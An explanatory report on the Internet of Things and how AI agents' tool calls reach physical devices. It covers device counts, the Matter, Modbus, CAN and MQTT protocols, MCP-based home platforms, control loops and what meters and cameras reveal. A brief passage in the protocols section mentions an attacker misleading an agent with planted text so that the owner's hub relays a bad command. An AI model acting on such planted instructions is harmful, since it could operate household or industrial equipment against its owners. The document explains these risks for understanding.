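# The Internet of Things and the Reach of AI Systems into the Physical World

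## What is the Internet of Things, and how far has it spread since 2008?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that carry sensors, actuators or both and exchange data over a network. Examples include a thermostat that its owner can adjust from a phone and a pump that sends pressure readings to a control room. Phones, laptops and servers are usually excluded, and the research firm Gartner makes the same distinction. *Internet of Things Adoption Base Expands* (Eddy, 2013) reports Gartner's definition as physical objects with embedded technology to communicate and to "sense or interact" with their own state or their surroundings, so a networked object that only measures something still qualifies.

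A sensor, such as the thermometer inside a refrigerator, turns a physical quantity into data. An actuator, such as the motor that lifts a garage door, turns a command into a physical change. A connected device, meaning any single object in the Internet of Things, may have either or both.

Industry has its own, older vocabulary. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. In an automatic car wash, a PLC typically detects where the car is and starts the brushes and sprays in the right order. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. A water company employee can use it to see on a screen that a tank is running low and start a pump several miles away. Operational technology (OT) is the broader term for the computers and networks that monitor and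 run physical processes. An airport's baggage belts run on OT, while its ticketing system is ordinary information technology.

A language-model agent, a much newer technology, is a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that pursues a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. If someone asks it to close up the house for the night, it might fetch a list of lamps, switch off any that are still on and then check the front door lock. Because the agent is only software, it needs an actuator to change anything in the physical world.

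Many devices in the Internet of Things reach the internet only through another device, and some don't reach it at all. According to figures from IoT Analytics, a German market research firm, published in IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), 24% of connected devices rely on Bluetooth, a short-range radio that usually reaches only a phone or a hub in the same building. Indirect connection is even more common among wired devices. IoT Analytics (2024) counted 0.7 billion wired hubs in 2023, such as gateways, routers and PLCs, and 23.4 billion wired end points that depend on a hub for any internet connection they have. Some plants keep their machines on a network with no outside connection. In *The Internet of Things*, Cisco's chief futurist, Evans (2011), described a loose collection of separate, purpose-built networks, and gave the example of a car, which has different networks for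 the engine, safety features and communications.

### The name, and Cisco's claim about 2008

Decades before the Internet of Things had a name, utilities were reading remote pumping stations over telephone lines and radio. Engineers called such links machine-to-machine communication. Most industrial equipment stayed on closed local networks until about 2010, according to IoT Analytics (2026), and its owners relied mainly on isolation to keep it secure.

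The phrase "Internet of Things" came out of retail supply chains. Kevin Ashton co-founded the Auto-ID Center, a research group that worked on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that identify an object to a nearby reader. In RFID Journal's *That 'Internet of Things' Thing* (2009), he recalled that the phrase probably began as the title of a presentation he gave at Procter & Gamble in 1999. He complained that people had typed, photographed or scanned nearly everything that computers held, and that people have too little time and attention to record the physical world well. He wanted computers to collect that data without human help. According to the Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's *The Origin of the Internet of Things*, the internet was needed because silicon was expensive. A tag cheap enough for every object had to use the smallest possible chip, so the data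 about the object had to be stored elsewhere.

In September 2008 Cisco, Ericsson, Sun Microsystems and about two dozen other organisations founded the IPSO Alliance to promote the use of the Internet Protocol, the addressing scheme of the public internet, in "smart objects". Histories of the Internet of Things often start in 2008, partly because of the alliance and partly because of Cisco's claim that connected things came to outnumber people at about that time.

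Evans made the claim in his 2011 paper and defined the Internet of Things as the moment of that crossing, which he placed between 2008 and 2009. He started from a Forrester Research estimate of 500 million internet-connected devices in 2003, or 0.08 for each of the 6.3 billion people then alive. For 2010 he gave 12.5 billion devices and 6.8 billion people, or 1.84 devices each. He said he took the 2003 figure and applied a finding that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years.

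The arithmetic does not work. At that rate the 2010 total would be

500 million × 2^(7 ÷ 5.32) ≈ 1.25 billion,

which is a tenth of the figure in the paper, and the number of devices would not reach 6.8 billion until about 2023. To get from 500 million to 12.5 billion in seven years, the total has to double roughly every 18 months. That happens to be the pace often quoted for Moore's law, the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and Evans mentions Moore's law in the same passage. He may have used it, though he does not say so. A curve at that pace does pass the world's population in the second half of 2008, so the date looks like a point read off a line between two estimates. Nobody counted the devices in 2008.

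The 5.32-year figure was also a poor choice because it describes networks rather than devices. 周涛 (2009), in *互联网的演化也满足Moore定律*, reproduces the news article that Evans cited. The Chinese researchers in that article measured autonomous systems, the separately run networks, such as a university's or an internet provider's, that together make up the internet. Funel (2019), in *The graph structure of the Internet at the Autonomous Systems level*, found that the internet, measured by its autonomous systems, roughly doubled in size between 2008 and 2017. Gartner's count of connected things rose about ninefold over nearly the same period.

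Evans attributed much of the jump to 12.5 billion to smartphones and tablets, which most people would not call "things" in this sense. Leaving out phones, tablets and PCs, Gartner (2014) put the total for 2009 at 0.9 billion. Carpenter's estimate in *BGP Growth over 15 years*, of about 700 million directly addressable devices on the internet at around that time, provides a rough cross-check. His figure is an undercount, since devices behind a home router normally share one public address, but it is far below 12.5 billion. On Gartner's stricter definition, things first outnumbered people in about 2017, when Gartner (2017) expected 8.4 billion to be in use.

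### What made the growth possible

In 2014 Gartner expected the cost of the components that connect a consumer device to the internet to approach one dollar. At that price, manufacturers can add a connection without much thought about who wants it. Gartner also expected "ghost" devices, whose owners never use the built-in connection, to become common.

Smartphones helped the Internet of Things spread. They were produced in such large numbers that the price of radios, motion sensors and low-power processors fell, and they became the control panel for products too small or too cheap to have a screen. Wireless networks improved over the same years. Third-generation mobile links became cheap enough for companies to connect equipment in bulk, and engineers developed low-power wide-area networks, which carry short messages over several kilometres from a device that may run for years on a battery.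 IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) put the number of connections on these low-power networks at 10 million in 2015 and 423 million in 2020.

The last ingredient was cloud services, which let manufacturers rent computing in remote data centres instead of building their own systems to store readings and send commands. By 2019 companies were offering more than 620 IoT platforms, IoT Analytics found, and many customers had begun to doubt that a general-purpose platform was worth the money. The cloud also allowed devices to stay simple. At the end of 2025 fewer than 1% of connected devices had a dedicated AI chip, so most of the AI that uses these devices runs elsewhere.

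### How many devices there are

IoT Analytics counted 18.5 billion connected devices in 2024 and 21.1 billion at the end of 2025. It expects 39 billion in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035.

A popular forecast put the number of connected devices at 50 billion by 2020. IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) traces the number to a 2010 presentation by Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of Ericsson, and to Evans's paper a year later. Both men's employers sold network equipment. IBM's forecast was even higher, at a trillion connected devices by 2015. By 2016, Evans had lowered his forecast to 30 billion for 2020, and Ericsson had lowered its forecast to 28 billion for 2021.

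IoT Analytics counted 11.7 billion IoT devices in 2020, but Evans's forecast also included phones and computers. With those added, the total was 21.7 billion, less than half of what he had forecast. The 2035 date also leaves out phones and computers. There were about 10 billion of them in 2020 and the number was hardly growing, so by Evans's definition the world should reach 50 billion in about 2030, ten years later than he forecast.

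Later forecasts also have a mixed record. In 2018 IoT Analytics predicted 21.5 billion devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right, but in 2020 it raised that forecast to 30.9 billion, which was too high by nearly half.

Nobody can directly count all the connected devices in use, so research firms generally start from sales figures, subtract a share for products that people have thrown away or replaced, and add up what remains from each year. They often cannot tell how many of these products ever go online. Bill Morelli of the research firm IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that about 90% of communications devices such as phones did, but perhaps only 50% of cars and accessories.

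The firms also count different things. IoT Analytics leaves out phones, computers and tablets, along with one-way technologies such as RFID, the tags that gave the Internet of Things its name. Where a hub gathers data from wired sensors, the firm counts only the hub. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) counts connections across more than 250 applications, including electronic shelf labels, televisions and smart speakers. *IoT forecast*, by Saunders and Kasujee (2026) at the consultancy Analysys Mason, covers only devices on mobile and low-power wide-area networks, so it excludes a light bulb on the home Wi-Fi.

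| Firm | Links it counts | Devices in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | All main wired and wireless links, but not wired sensors behind a hub | 21.1 billion | Over 50 billion by 2035 |
| Transforma Insights | Short-range, mobile, low-power wide-area and satellite | 21 billion | 48 billion in 2035 |
| Analysys Mason | Mobile and low-power wide-area only | Over 4 billion | Over 8.4 billion by 2034 |

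The close match between the top two rows is partly luck. Transforma Insights estimates that 2.4 billion devices were on mobile networks in 2025. For the same category, IoT Analytics estimates 4.7 billion, according to Bug's *Broj IoT veza porastao je za 13 % u 2025*, and Berg Insight estimates 4.2 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). Mobile connections should be the easiest kind to count, because operators bill for them. Since even these estimates differ by a factor of almost two, the rest of the total deserves less trust.

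Some estimates are much higher. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform cites an International Data Corporation (IDC) figure of 40 billion devices in 2023, compared with 16.6 billion from IoT Analytics. Adding the 23.4 billion wired end points that IoT Analytics excludes would bring its total to 40 billion as well. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how much the count depends on one rule about hubs.

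### Cars, appliances, traffic signals and industrial equipment

The most reliable figure is for cars. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, put automotive connections at 400 million in 2025. That figure excludes China, which has about two thirds of all the connections that Analysys Mason counts. General Motors alone passed 16 million connected vehicles in 2021. A modern car has sensors for its speed, position and tyre pressure, and often cameras and radar that monitor the road around it. Motors and valves operate its brakes, steering, locks and windows. An owner's phone app can usually control only a few functions, such as the door locks and heating, while computers inside the car handle steering and braking.

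Only an upper limit is available for the number of connected household appliances. Transforma Insights puts consumer devices at almost 60% of its total, or more than 12 billion, but that includes televisions, speakers and portable electronics as well as washing machines and ovens, so the number of household appliances must be far smaller. A washing machine senses water level and temperature, and it can open a valve, turn a drum and lock its own door. An oven moves very little, but its heating counts as a physical action for safety purposes. Robot vacuum cleaners are unusual because they move around the home.

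Traffic signals are the hardest of the four to count. None of the market totals above lists them separately, though in Analysys Mason's forecast they presumably fall under "smart cities". The usual estimate for the United States is a little over 300,000 signals, with or without a network link, which would be a tiny fraction of a worldwide count of 21 billion. A signal controller detects vehicles through wire loops under the road surface, cameras or radar, and pedestrians through a push button. It can only switch lamps, but those lamps direct other people's vehicles, so signals matter more than their number suggests.

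Industrial equipment senses pressure, flow, temperature and vibration, and it can move machinery such as pumps, valves, conveyor belts, robot arms and cranes. IoT Analytics attributes 45% of all connected devices, about 9.5 billion, to enterprises, but that includes offices and shops as well as factories. The 2023 figure of 0.7 billion wired hubs is a closer guide to the number of industrial controllers, though it is still too high because it includes routers. The machinery maker Caterpillar alone passed 1.5 million connected machines and other assets in 2024.

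Many connected devices cannot move anything. Utilities had 240 million connections outside China in 2025, and Saunders notes that these mostly send small packets of data such as meter readings and fault alerts. Many electricity meters are an exception, because they contain a switch that lets the supplier cut off the power remotely. Trackers, which report the location of a container or pallet, made up more than a tenth of connections outside China. The LoRa Alliance (2026), an industry group for one type of low-power network, announced 150 million devices in September 2026. Its examples include meters, tracked pallets, bicycles and panic buttons, and the only device among them with an obvious moving part is a smart padlock. Transforma Insights expects shelf labels, which can change the price on a small screen, to be among the largest groups by 2035.

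IoT Analytics' total of 21 billion devices does not measure how much machinery a command could reach. It overstates that reach by including devices such as soil sensors, which have no actuators. It also understates it by counting a programmable logic controller (PLC) as one device and leaving out the instruments, valves and motors wired to it, which may number more than a hundred.

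## How does an AI model's command reach a motor or a valve?

A language model produces only text. Before that text can turn a motor, other software has to recognise a command in it, check the command, translate it into a form the device accepts and deliver it. A small computer inside the device then switches the current.

### From a hot bedroom to a compressor

Suppose a bedroom has a connected air conditioner set to 26 °C. The room is at 27 °C, and the owner types "the bedroom is too hot" on a phone to an assistant such as Claude.

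The air conditioner already measures the temperature with a thermistor, a bead of material whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. A microcontroller, a cheap computer on a single chip, measures the voltage across the bead and converts it to a number. The air conditioner sends that number over Wi-Fi or Thread, a low-power radio network for home devices, to a hub such as a smart speaker. The hub passes it to a cloud service, which stores the device's latest state and often its history.

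That cloud service may belong to the maker of the air conditioner or to the company that runs the home platform. Commands can come back the same way, so an instruction to a device in the next room may first travel to a distant data centre. Commands can also take a shorter route. According to its developer documentation, Google can scan the home network for a maker's devices, check which ones it can control there, and send commands directly from a speaker or display in the house.

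On the assistant's side, the model works inside a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness gives the model the owner's message and a list of tools. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as a function that a server makes available to a model so that it can act in the real world. Each tool has a description in ordinary words and a list of the inputs it needs. The model knows nothing else about the house, so it starts by calling a tool that finds the bedroom's devices and reads their state. A simplified mock-up of the result looks like this:

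```
device:  bedroom-ac        room: Bedroom
OnOff.OnOff:                           true
Thermostat.SystemMode:                 Cool
Thermostat.LocalTemperature:           2700
Thermostat.OccupiedCoolingSetpoint:    2600
FanControl.PercentCurrent:             40
```

The names come from Matter, an industry standard for home devices. Matter groups a device's functions into "clusters", such as Thermostat and FanControl. Each cluster has attributes, which software can read and sometimes change, and many also have commands. Temperatures are in hundredths of a degree, so 2700 means 27 °C.

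The model has to work out that "too hot" calls for a lower cooling target and notice that the air conditioner is already on. Seo, Yang and colleagues point out in *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated home for testing agents, that some commands work only in the right order. For example, they note that a device may need a power-on command before it accepts a fan speed. If the house had two bedrooms with air conditioners, the model would have to find out which one the owner meant. Gemini, Google's assistant, now asks a short question in such cases instead of guessing, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026).

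The model then writes its tool call:

```
tool:     send_command
device:   bedroom-ac
cluster:  Thermostat
command:  SetpointRaiseLower
fields:   Mode = Cool, Amount = -20
```

In this command Matter uses tenths of a degree, so −20 lowers the target by 2 °C, to 24 °C. A model could easily miss the change of units and write −2, which would lower the target by only 0.2 °C. A format check would not catch the mistake, because the command would still be valid. Platforms can avoid this by giving the model a simpler tool that takes values in degrees.

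Software checks permission before a command reaches the air conditioner, often in more than one place. The assistant may ask the user. Claude asks before it calls any tool from Home Assistant, an open-source home platform, according to the platform's *Model Context Protocol*. The platform may refuse some kinds of action. A Matter device also holds a list of the controllers allowed to change its settings.

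If the command passes, the platform translates it into a Matter message and the hub sends it over the radio link. The microcontroller checks that the new target is within the device's limits (the standard's default minimum for cooling is 16 °C), stores it and sends back a confirmation. It then compares the 24 °C target with the 27 °C in the room and speeds up the compressor, the motor-driven pump that moves heat out of the house.

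The confirmation means only that the device accepted a new target. The room is still at 27 °C, and an agent that checks again five seconds later should not conclude that the command failed. Seo and colleagues designed SimuHome to reproduce this lag. It recalculates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second, and a simulated room cools gradually. Scheduled commands are harder to check, because an agent in SimuHome gets confirmation that its schedule exists but no error message if a command later fails, so it has to read the device again to find out.

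### Device protocols and what their designers assumed

A protocol is an agreed format for messages. The protocols that carry commands to devices differ most in whether the receiver checks who sent a message, which is called authentication. The designers of Modbus, CAN and MQTT left authentication out.

| Protocol | Where it is common | Introduced | Authentication in the original design | Added later |
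|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | PLCs, meters, motor drives | 1979 | None | Certificates, in an optional 2018 variant |
| CAN | Cars | 1986 | None | Cryptographic tags on some messages in some vehicles |
| SNMP | US traffic signals, network equipment | 1988 | A shared word, sent unencrypted | Full authentication and encryption in version 3 |
| MQTT | Homes, vehicles, industry | 1999 | None | Optional passwords, certificates and encryption |
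| OPC UA | Factories and utilities | 2006 | Certificates and user accounts, which the owner can switch off | – |
| Matter | Homes | 2022 | Compulsory certificates and encryption | – |

A Modbus command can contain very little. Modicon created the protocol for its own programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A complete instruction might consist of unit 17, function 6 (write one register), register 1 and value 3. A register is a numbered slot in the controller's memory. If register 1 holds the target level of a water tank in metres, the controller will open the inlet valve until the water reaches 3 metres. The message has no place for a name, a password or a key, and it doesn't indicate that the 3 is in metres. Modicon's engineers could reasonably assume that anyone connected to the cable was already inside the plant, but this stopped being true when owners linked the cable to office networks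 and the internet.

The Bosch engineers who designed the CAN bus, the shared wiring that links the computers in a car, made much the same assumption. Every computer on the wire receives every message. An identifier at the start of each message gives its priority and its subject, such as wheel speed, but not its sender. A checksum catches errors from electrical noise but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate a correct checksum. Carmakers now put gateways between the internet-connected part of the network and the part that handles the brakes and steering.

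MQTT, a messaging protocol, came from a project to monitor oil pipelines over expensive satellite links, so its designers wanted very short messages. A device publishes its readings under a topic, such as "home/bedroom/temperature", to a central server called a broker, which forwards them to every program that has subscribed to the topic. Commands travel the same way. If the owner never sets a password, anyone who can connect to the broker can read every topic and publish commands. MQTT leaves the meaning of a message to whoever writes the software at each end. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents and connected devices, notes that protocols of this kind carry readings and commands efficiently but cannot express goals or capabilities. A model that receives only "24" needs another source to determine whether that is a temperature, a percentage or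 an hour.

In industry, OPC UA can supply much of the missing meaning by attaching a name, a data type and a unit to each value. It also supports signed and encrypted connections. Plants often use OPC UA between the control room and a gateway, and Modbus between the gateway and the machines. The Modbus link still has no authentication, even when the OPC UA connection is secure.

Matter's designers assumed that a home network might contain a hostile device. When the owner adds a product by scanning its code, the product proves it is genuine with a certificate from its maker, then receives a second certificate for that home. After that, both ends of a connection authenticate each other and encrypt what they send. This protects the air conditioner from a stranger on the Wi-Fi, but not from a bad command that arrives through the owner's own hub. The message looks the same whether the owner chose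 24 °C, an agent misread the request, or an attacker misled the agent with planted text.

The signal controller at a road junction is a computer in a roadside cabinet. In the United States, city traffic centres usually communicate with it through NTCIP, a family of standards built on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. The centre normally selects a timing plan, which sets the length of the full cycle and each direction's share of green, and leaves the switching of individual lamps to the controller. The controller runs the plan and extends a green when its detectors register more cars.

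### What MCP changed

Language models could use devices before 2024, but developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and platform. With 5 assistants and 20 platforms, that means 100 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. If every assistant and platform adopts it, each needs only one implementation, or 25 in all. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* reports that Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft now support it.

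The platform runs an MCP server, and the assistant contains an MCP client. The client requests a list of tools from the server and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. MCP therefore works on top of the device protocols and doesn't replace them. Shivam similarly explains in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* that Matter lets products from different brands work together, while MCP lets an AI application use the platform that controls them. MCP does not require servers to authenticate their clients, which Engadget lists among the serious security flaws that experts have criticised. Security therefore depends heavily on the protections each platform adds.

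Google opened its version, Home MCP, to early access on 16 September 2026. It lets outside agents inspect the devices in a Google Home, read their history and operate supported controls. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) names Claude among the supported agents, and Shivam adds ChatGPT. Much of what an agent can do only involves reading data, such as counting the loads of laundry in a week or finding the camera clips from when the children came home.

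Access is still limited. The owner needs a $20-a-month subscription in the United States and has to create a developer project with Google, configure a sign-in screen and obtain credentials. Google suggests having the agent do this work, but Constantin found that the prompt Google supplied still pointed to a test server.

The agent connects through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application access without sharing a password. Google blocks some actions regardless of what the user has approved, including unlocking doors, opening garage doors and disarming alarms, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. Google's documentation still warns that a connected agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". An update in November 2026 added control of thermostats and fans, which the agent needs to cool the hot bedroom, as well as robot vacuum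 cleaners, kitchen appliances and car chargers, GoogleWatchBlog reports.

Home Assistant leaves more of these choices to the owner. Shivam writes that users pick one by one the devices an agent may reach, which is true of Device control, one of the platform's several sets of tools. Another set can read every device, log and history in the home and perform any action, presumably including unlocking a door. According to Home Assistant, the main address that an owner gives to an agent offers all the sets by default. It requires an administrator's account, and the owner can make it read-only, but that setting is off by default.

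Amazon uses MCP in the opposite direction. Its toolkit documentation describes Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, as the MCP client, which means that Alexa+ calls other companies' tools. In *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (23 July 2026), Amazon offers MCP to service providers such as the travel site Priceline and the ride company Lyft, so that customers can book through Alexa+. The integration does not let Claude or ChatGPT operate the devices in an Alexa home.

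Amazon offers device makers a separate toolkit, also in preview. With it, they can describe a product's features by chatting with an Alexa+ agent or uploading a specification, according to Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home*. Alexa+ then matches a customer's request to one of those features. In Amazon's example, a parent says a football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only cold water, and Alexa+ picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles.

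Since the November update, agents can also create and edit automations through Google's Home MCP. An automation is a stored rule, such as starting the bedroom air conditioner at 9 p.m. if the room is above 25 °C. Google still blocks security-related actions, and an agent can switch an automation off but cannot delete it. Once the rule exists, simpler software runs it every evening without the model, responding faster and behaving the same way each time.

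### Control loops and set points

Control of the air conditioner is divided similarly. The agent's command sets the target temperature, or set point, to 24 °C. The air conditioner then runs a control loop, repeatedly measuring the temperature, comparing it with the set point and correcting it. The simplest controllers only switch equipment on and off. A basic thermostat might start the cooling at 24.5 °C and stop it at 23.5 °C. The gap keeps the compressor from starting and stopping every few seconds.

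Many machines need finer control and use some form of this rule:

output = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of error)

A PID controller calculates its command from the error, which is the difference between the set point and the measurement. It adds three terms. The proportional term grows with the error, the integral term removes a small error that would otherwise persist, and the derivative term reduces the command as the measurement approaches the set point, to avoid overshooting. Engineers choose a constant for each term to suit the machine. A cheap chip can do the calculation in a tiny fraction of a second.

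A modern air conditioner has several control loops, one inside another. The agent's command changed only the target temperature in the outermost loop. That loop compares the room's temperature with the 24 °C target and sets the compressor's speed. A faster loop holds the motor at that speed, and an even faster one adjusts the current in the motor's windings thousands of times a second.

In supervisory control, a person or program chooses set points or schedules while a faster local controller does the moment-to-moment work. The practice is much older than language models. The traffic centre uses it when selecting a timing plan, and so does a water company employee who raises the target level of a tank from a SCADA screen, leaving a PLC at the site to open and close the valve. A model connected to the SCADA software can set the target level instead, without any change to the valve or its controller.

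This arrangement keeps working when the connection is poor. If the internet link fails just after the command arrives, the air conditioner keeps holding 24 °C. It would also hold a bad set point, because the loop does not check whether an allowed target is sensible. People and independent safety systems have to catch those errors.

### What a three-second delay rules out

Suppose a remote language model takes 3 seconds from receiving a reading to returning a command. Whether that is slow depends on the equipment. Engineers often describe a system by its response time, τ, defined as the time it takes to complete about 63% of its reaction to a sudden change. After t seconds, a simple system has completed

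1 − e^(−t/τ)

of the reaction. For a bedroom, τ might be about 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. For a small electric motor it might be about 50 milliseconds. The delay as a share of each is

- room: 3 ÷ 10,800 ≈ 0.0003
- motor: 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

While the model is working, the room completes about 0.03% of its reaction. If the room is drifting by 3 °C in total, its temperature changes by less than a thousandth of a degree in that time, which is too little for an ordinary thermistor to detect. A strong air conditioner changes the temperature faster, but even with a response time of ten minutes, the model's delay would be only 0.5% of that response time. The motor completes 95% of its reaction in 0.15 seconds, so by the time the model's correction arrives, the reading it was based on is 60 motor response times old.

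Late corrections can do harm. In a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the head, a bather who finds the water cold may turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again, and then be scalded. A controller acting on old readings can overcorrect in the same way, swinging back and forth, and the swings may grow. A common rule of thumb is to measure and correct at least ten times within the response time. By that rule, a model with a 3-second delay should not directly control anything that responds in less than about 30 seconds, and the 50-millisecond motor needs a correction at least every 5 milliseconds.

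A car travelling at 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, covers 90 metres in 3 seconds, so braking for a pedestrian has to be handled by a computer in the car. A remote model can still choose the destination or warm the cabin before the owner gets in.

A remote language model therefore suits jobs such as choosing temperatures, scheduling irrigation or car charging, selecting a traffic timing plan and using a pump's history to find the likely cause of a fault. Motor speed, steering, balance and the protection of electrical circuits need fast local control. Some slow equipment also needs it for safety functions. A garage door may take 15 seconds to close, and a model could reasonably decide when to close it, but the door has to stop within a fraction of a second if it touches a child.

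A delay that the equipment can tolerate may still be too long for the people using it. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, was much better at scheduling tasks but took three to five times as long as the faster models. They judged it impractical for real-time use in a home. If the faster models took 3 seconds, GPT-5.1 would need 9 to 15. A bedroom's temperature would hardly change in that time, but people expect a light to come on right away when they ask.

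Running a small model in the home or on the device removes part of the delay, because commands don't have to travel over the internet, and the model keeps working when the connection fails. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that owners can already connect a model on their own computer instead of one in the cloud. Home Assistant's older voice assistant handles a fixed list of commands without a language model. Sevinç and colleagues list language models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that can run on hardware ranging from microcontrollers to local graphics processors. Several of these models can call tools.

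A small model still has to write its command one word fragment at a time. If it produces 50 fragments a second, a 30-fragment command takes 0.6 seconds, which is 12 times the motor's response time. That is fast enough for lights and many slow processes, but the motor still needs its own controller.

Small neural networks that don't produce language can be much faster. One might classify a vibration or spot an obstacle and pass the result straight to a controller. Sevinç and colleagues propose an arrangement in which AI on the device acts within milliseconds, AI on a nearby hub or server coordinates several devices over seconds, and AI in the cloud spends minutes or hours on plans. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, argue for a similar split, with quick reactions handled locally and strategy handled in the cloud. Both papers offer designs rather than measurements,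 but the arithmetic above also supports this split. AI on the device can do only narrow jobs because, as Sevinç and colleagues note, it has strict limits on memory, computing power and energy.

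## What can AI systems perceive through connected devices?

The air conditioner's reading of 27 °C needed little interpretation, because its owner was complaining about the temperature. More often, the useful fact is one that no sensor measures directly, so software has to infer it. For example, an electricity company wants to use its records of energy use to find out which homes charge a car, and a camera company wants to use its video to tell the owner that a parcel is gone. How often the sensor reports limits what the software can infer.

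### A kettle on the electricity meter

Suppose a 2 kW kettle runs for 3 minutes in a home where nothing else is on. It uses

2 kW × (3 ÷ 60) hours = 0.1 kWh.

A 200 W device that runs for half an hour uses the same amount:

0.2 kW × 0.5 hours = 0.1 kWh.

A kettle that runs briefly and a lower-power appliance that runs for longer can use the same amount of energy in half an hour. If a smart meter reports only once in that time, an AI system can't tell them apart from that reading alone. A meter that reports more often makes the kettle easy to identify because it records the short spike in power.

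| Meter reports every | Readings that include the kettle | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 180 | A jump of 2,000 W lasting 3 minutes |
| 10 seconds | About 18 | The same jump with slightly blurred edges |
| 1 minute | 3 or 4 | A short, heavy load |
| 30 minutes | 1 or 2 | 0.1 kWh in total |

The interval can be at most half as long as the event to guarantee that at least one reading falls entirely within it. For this kettle, that is 90 seconds.

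Long, heavy loads are much easier to find. A car charging at 7 kW for four hours adds 3.5 kWh to each of about eight consecutive half-hourly readings, and few other things in a home do that. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* that more than 80% of Irish households have half-hourly meters. They searched the records of 2,968 of these meters and found substantial car charging in 283, though they had no list of car owners to check against.

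For smaller appliances, they added a short questionnaire about the home. They tested the method on one Irish household over seven months, estimating the share of electricity that went to each category, such as cooking or lighting. The average error was 18.1 percentage points using only meter data and assuming a typical Irish home, 3.3 using only the questionnaire, and 3.2 using both. The reference was itself an estimate from the electricity supplier's app, so the test shows only how well two estimates agree. Even so, the questionnaire was far more useful than the meter data for this household. But a questionnaire can't show how much people use what they own. In one British test house, the software predicted 30.2 kWh a month for a washing machine that used 3.4.

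Faster readings help, but some appliances remain hard to detect. In *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation*, Peeris, Thennakoon and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 10-second data from houses excluded from the training data. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of an appliance's running time and raises few false alarms. In the British test house, NILMFormer scored 95.8% for the kettle but only 28.4% for the washing machine, which was still the best washing machine score of the five models. Its other scores imply that it caught most of the washing machine's running time, but that roughly five in six of its "washing" labels were wrong. Unlike a kettle, which is either on or off, a washing machine heats, turns, pauses and spins, and often draws little power.

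The task would probably be even harder in real homes, because the researchers added up the readings of five appliances instead of using the whole house's supply. But they trained each model only briefly for this test, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

*NILMFormer* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French electricity company EDF already uses the NILMFormer model to produce weekly appliance estimates for about 3.6 million customers who have agreed to the analysis. On the island of Réunion, EDF also used the model to work out when some customers were charging their cars.

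### Cameras

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Wyze, which makes home cameras, tested 32 of these models on 1,118 clips that its customers had posted to a forum (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026, *OpenHome*). Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 81.2%, and the best open-weight model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, scored 57.9%.

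| Question | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|
| What changed during the clip? | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| What should the homeowner do? | 89.5% | 55.0% |
| What is the person or animal trying to do? | 87.2% | 48.1% |
| How many are there? | 66.1% | 46.5% |
| In what order did things happen? | 65.7% | 43.2% |

Owners who want to keep video at home can run an open-weight model on a powerful computer there, but based on these results, they would lose a lot of accuracy.

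Wyze gave the models one frame per second, so anything that starts and finishes between two frames is missing. Someone who falls in under a second may appear standing in one frame and on the floor in the next. The images were also small, about 596 by 335 pixels, so a person 60 pixels tall in an ordinary high-definition frame would shrink to about 19. Unless the software crops the image first, this is a bigger problem for street cameras, which often cover a wide area from high on a pole.

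The scores are a poor guide to how well a model would interpret footage from a living-room camera. Fewer than one question in ten involved an indoor scene, and more than half involved animals, presumably because people like to share clips of bears and foxes. Earlier Gemini and GPT models helped to write the questions, which may have favoured newer models from the same families. Wyze excluded questions about people's identities, so the test does not measure face recognition.

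Care of older people is one of the strongest reasons to put such a camera indoors. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included it among seven categories of unusual event in 1,203 home videos, and found that the models of the time had significant limitations. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 53.5% in the Wyze test. Models have improved a good deal since.

### Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi can detect people who aren't carrying any device. A body reflects and absorbs radio waves, so someone walking through a room changes the signal between a router and a laptop. Many routers already collect the necessary measurements to aim their signal. The router sends a known test packet, and the laptop measures how it arrived and sends back a compressed report.

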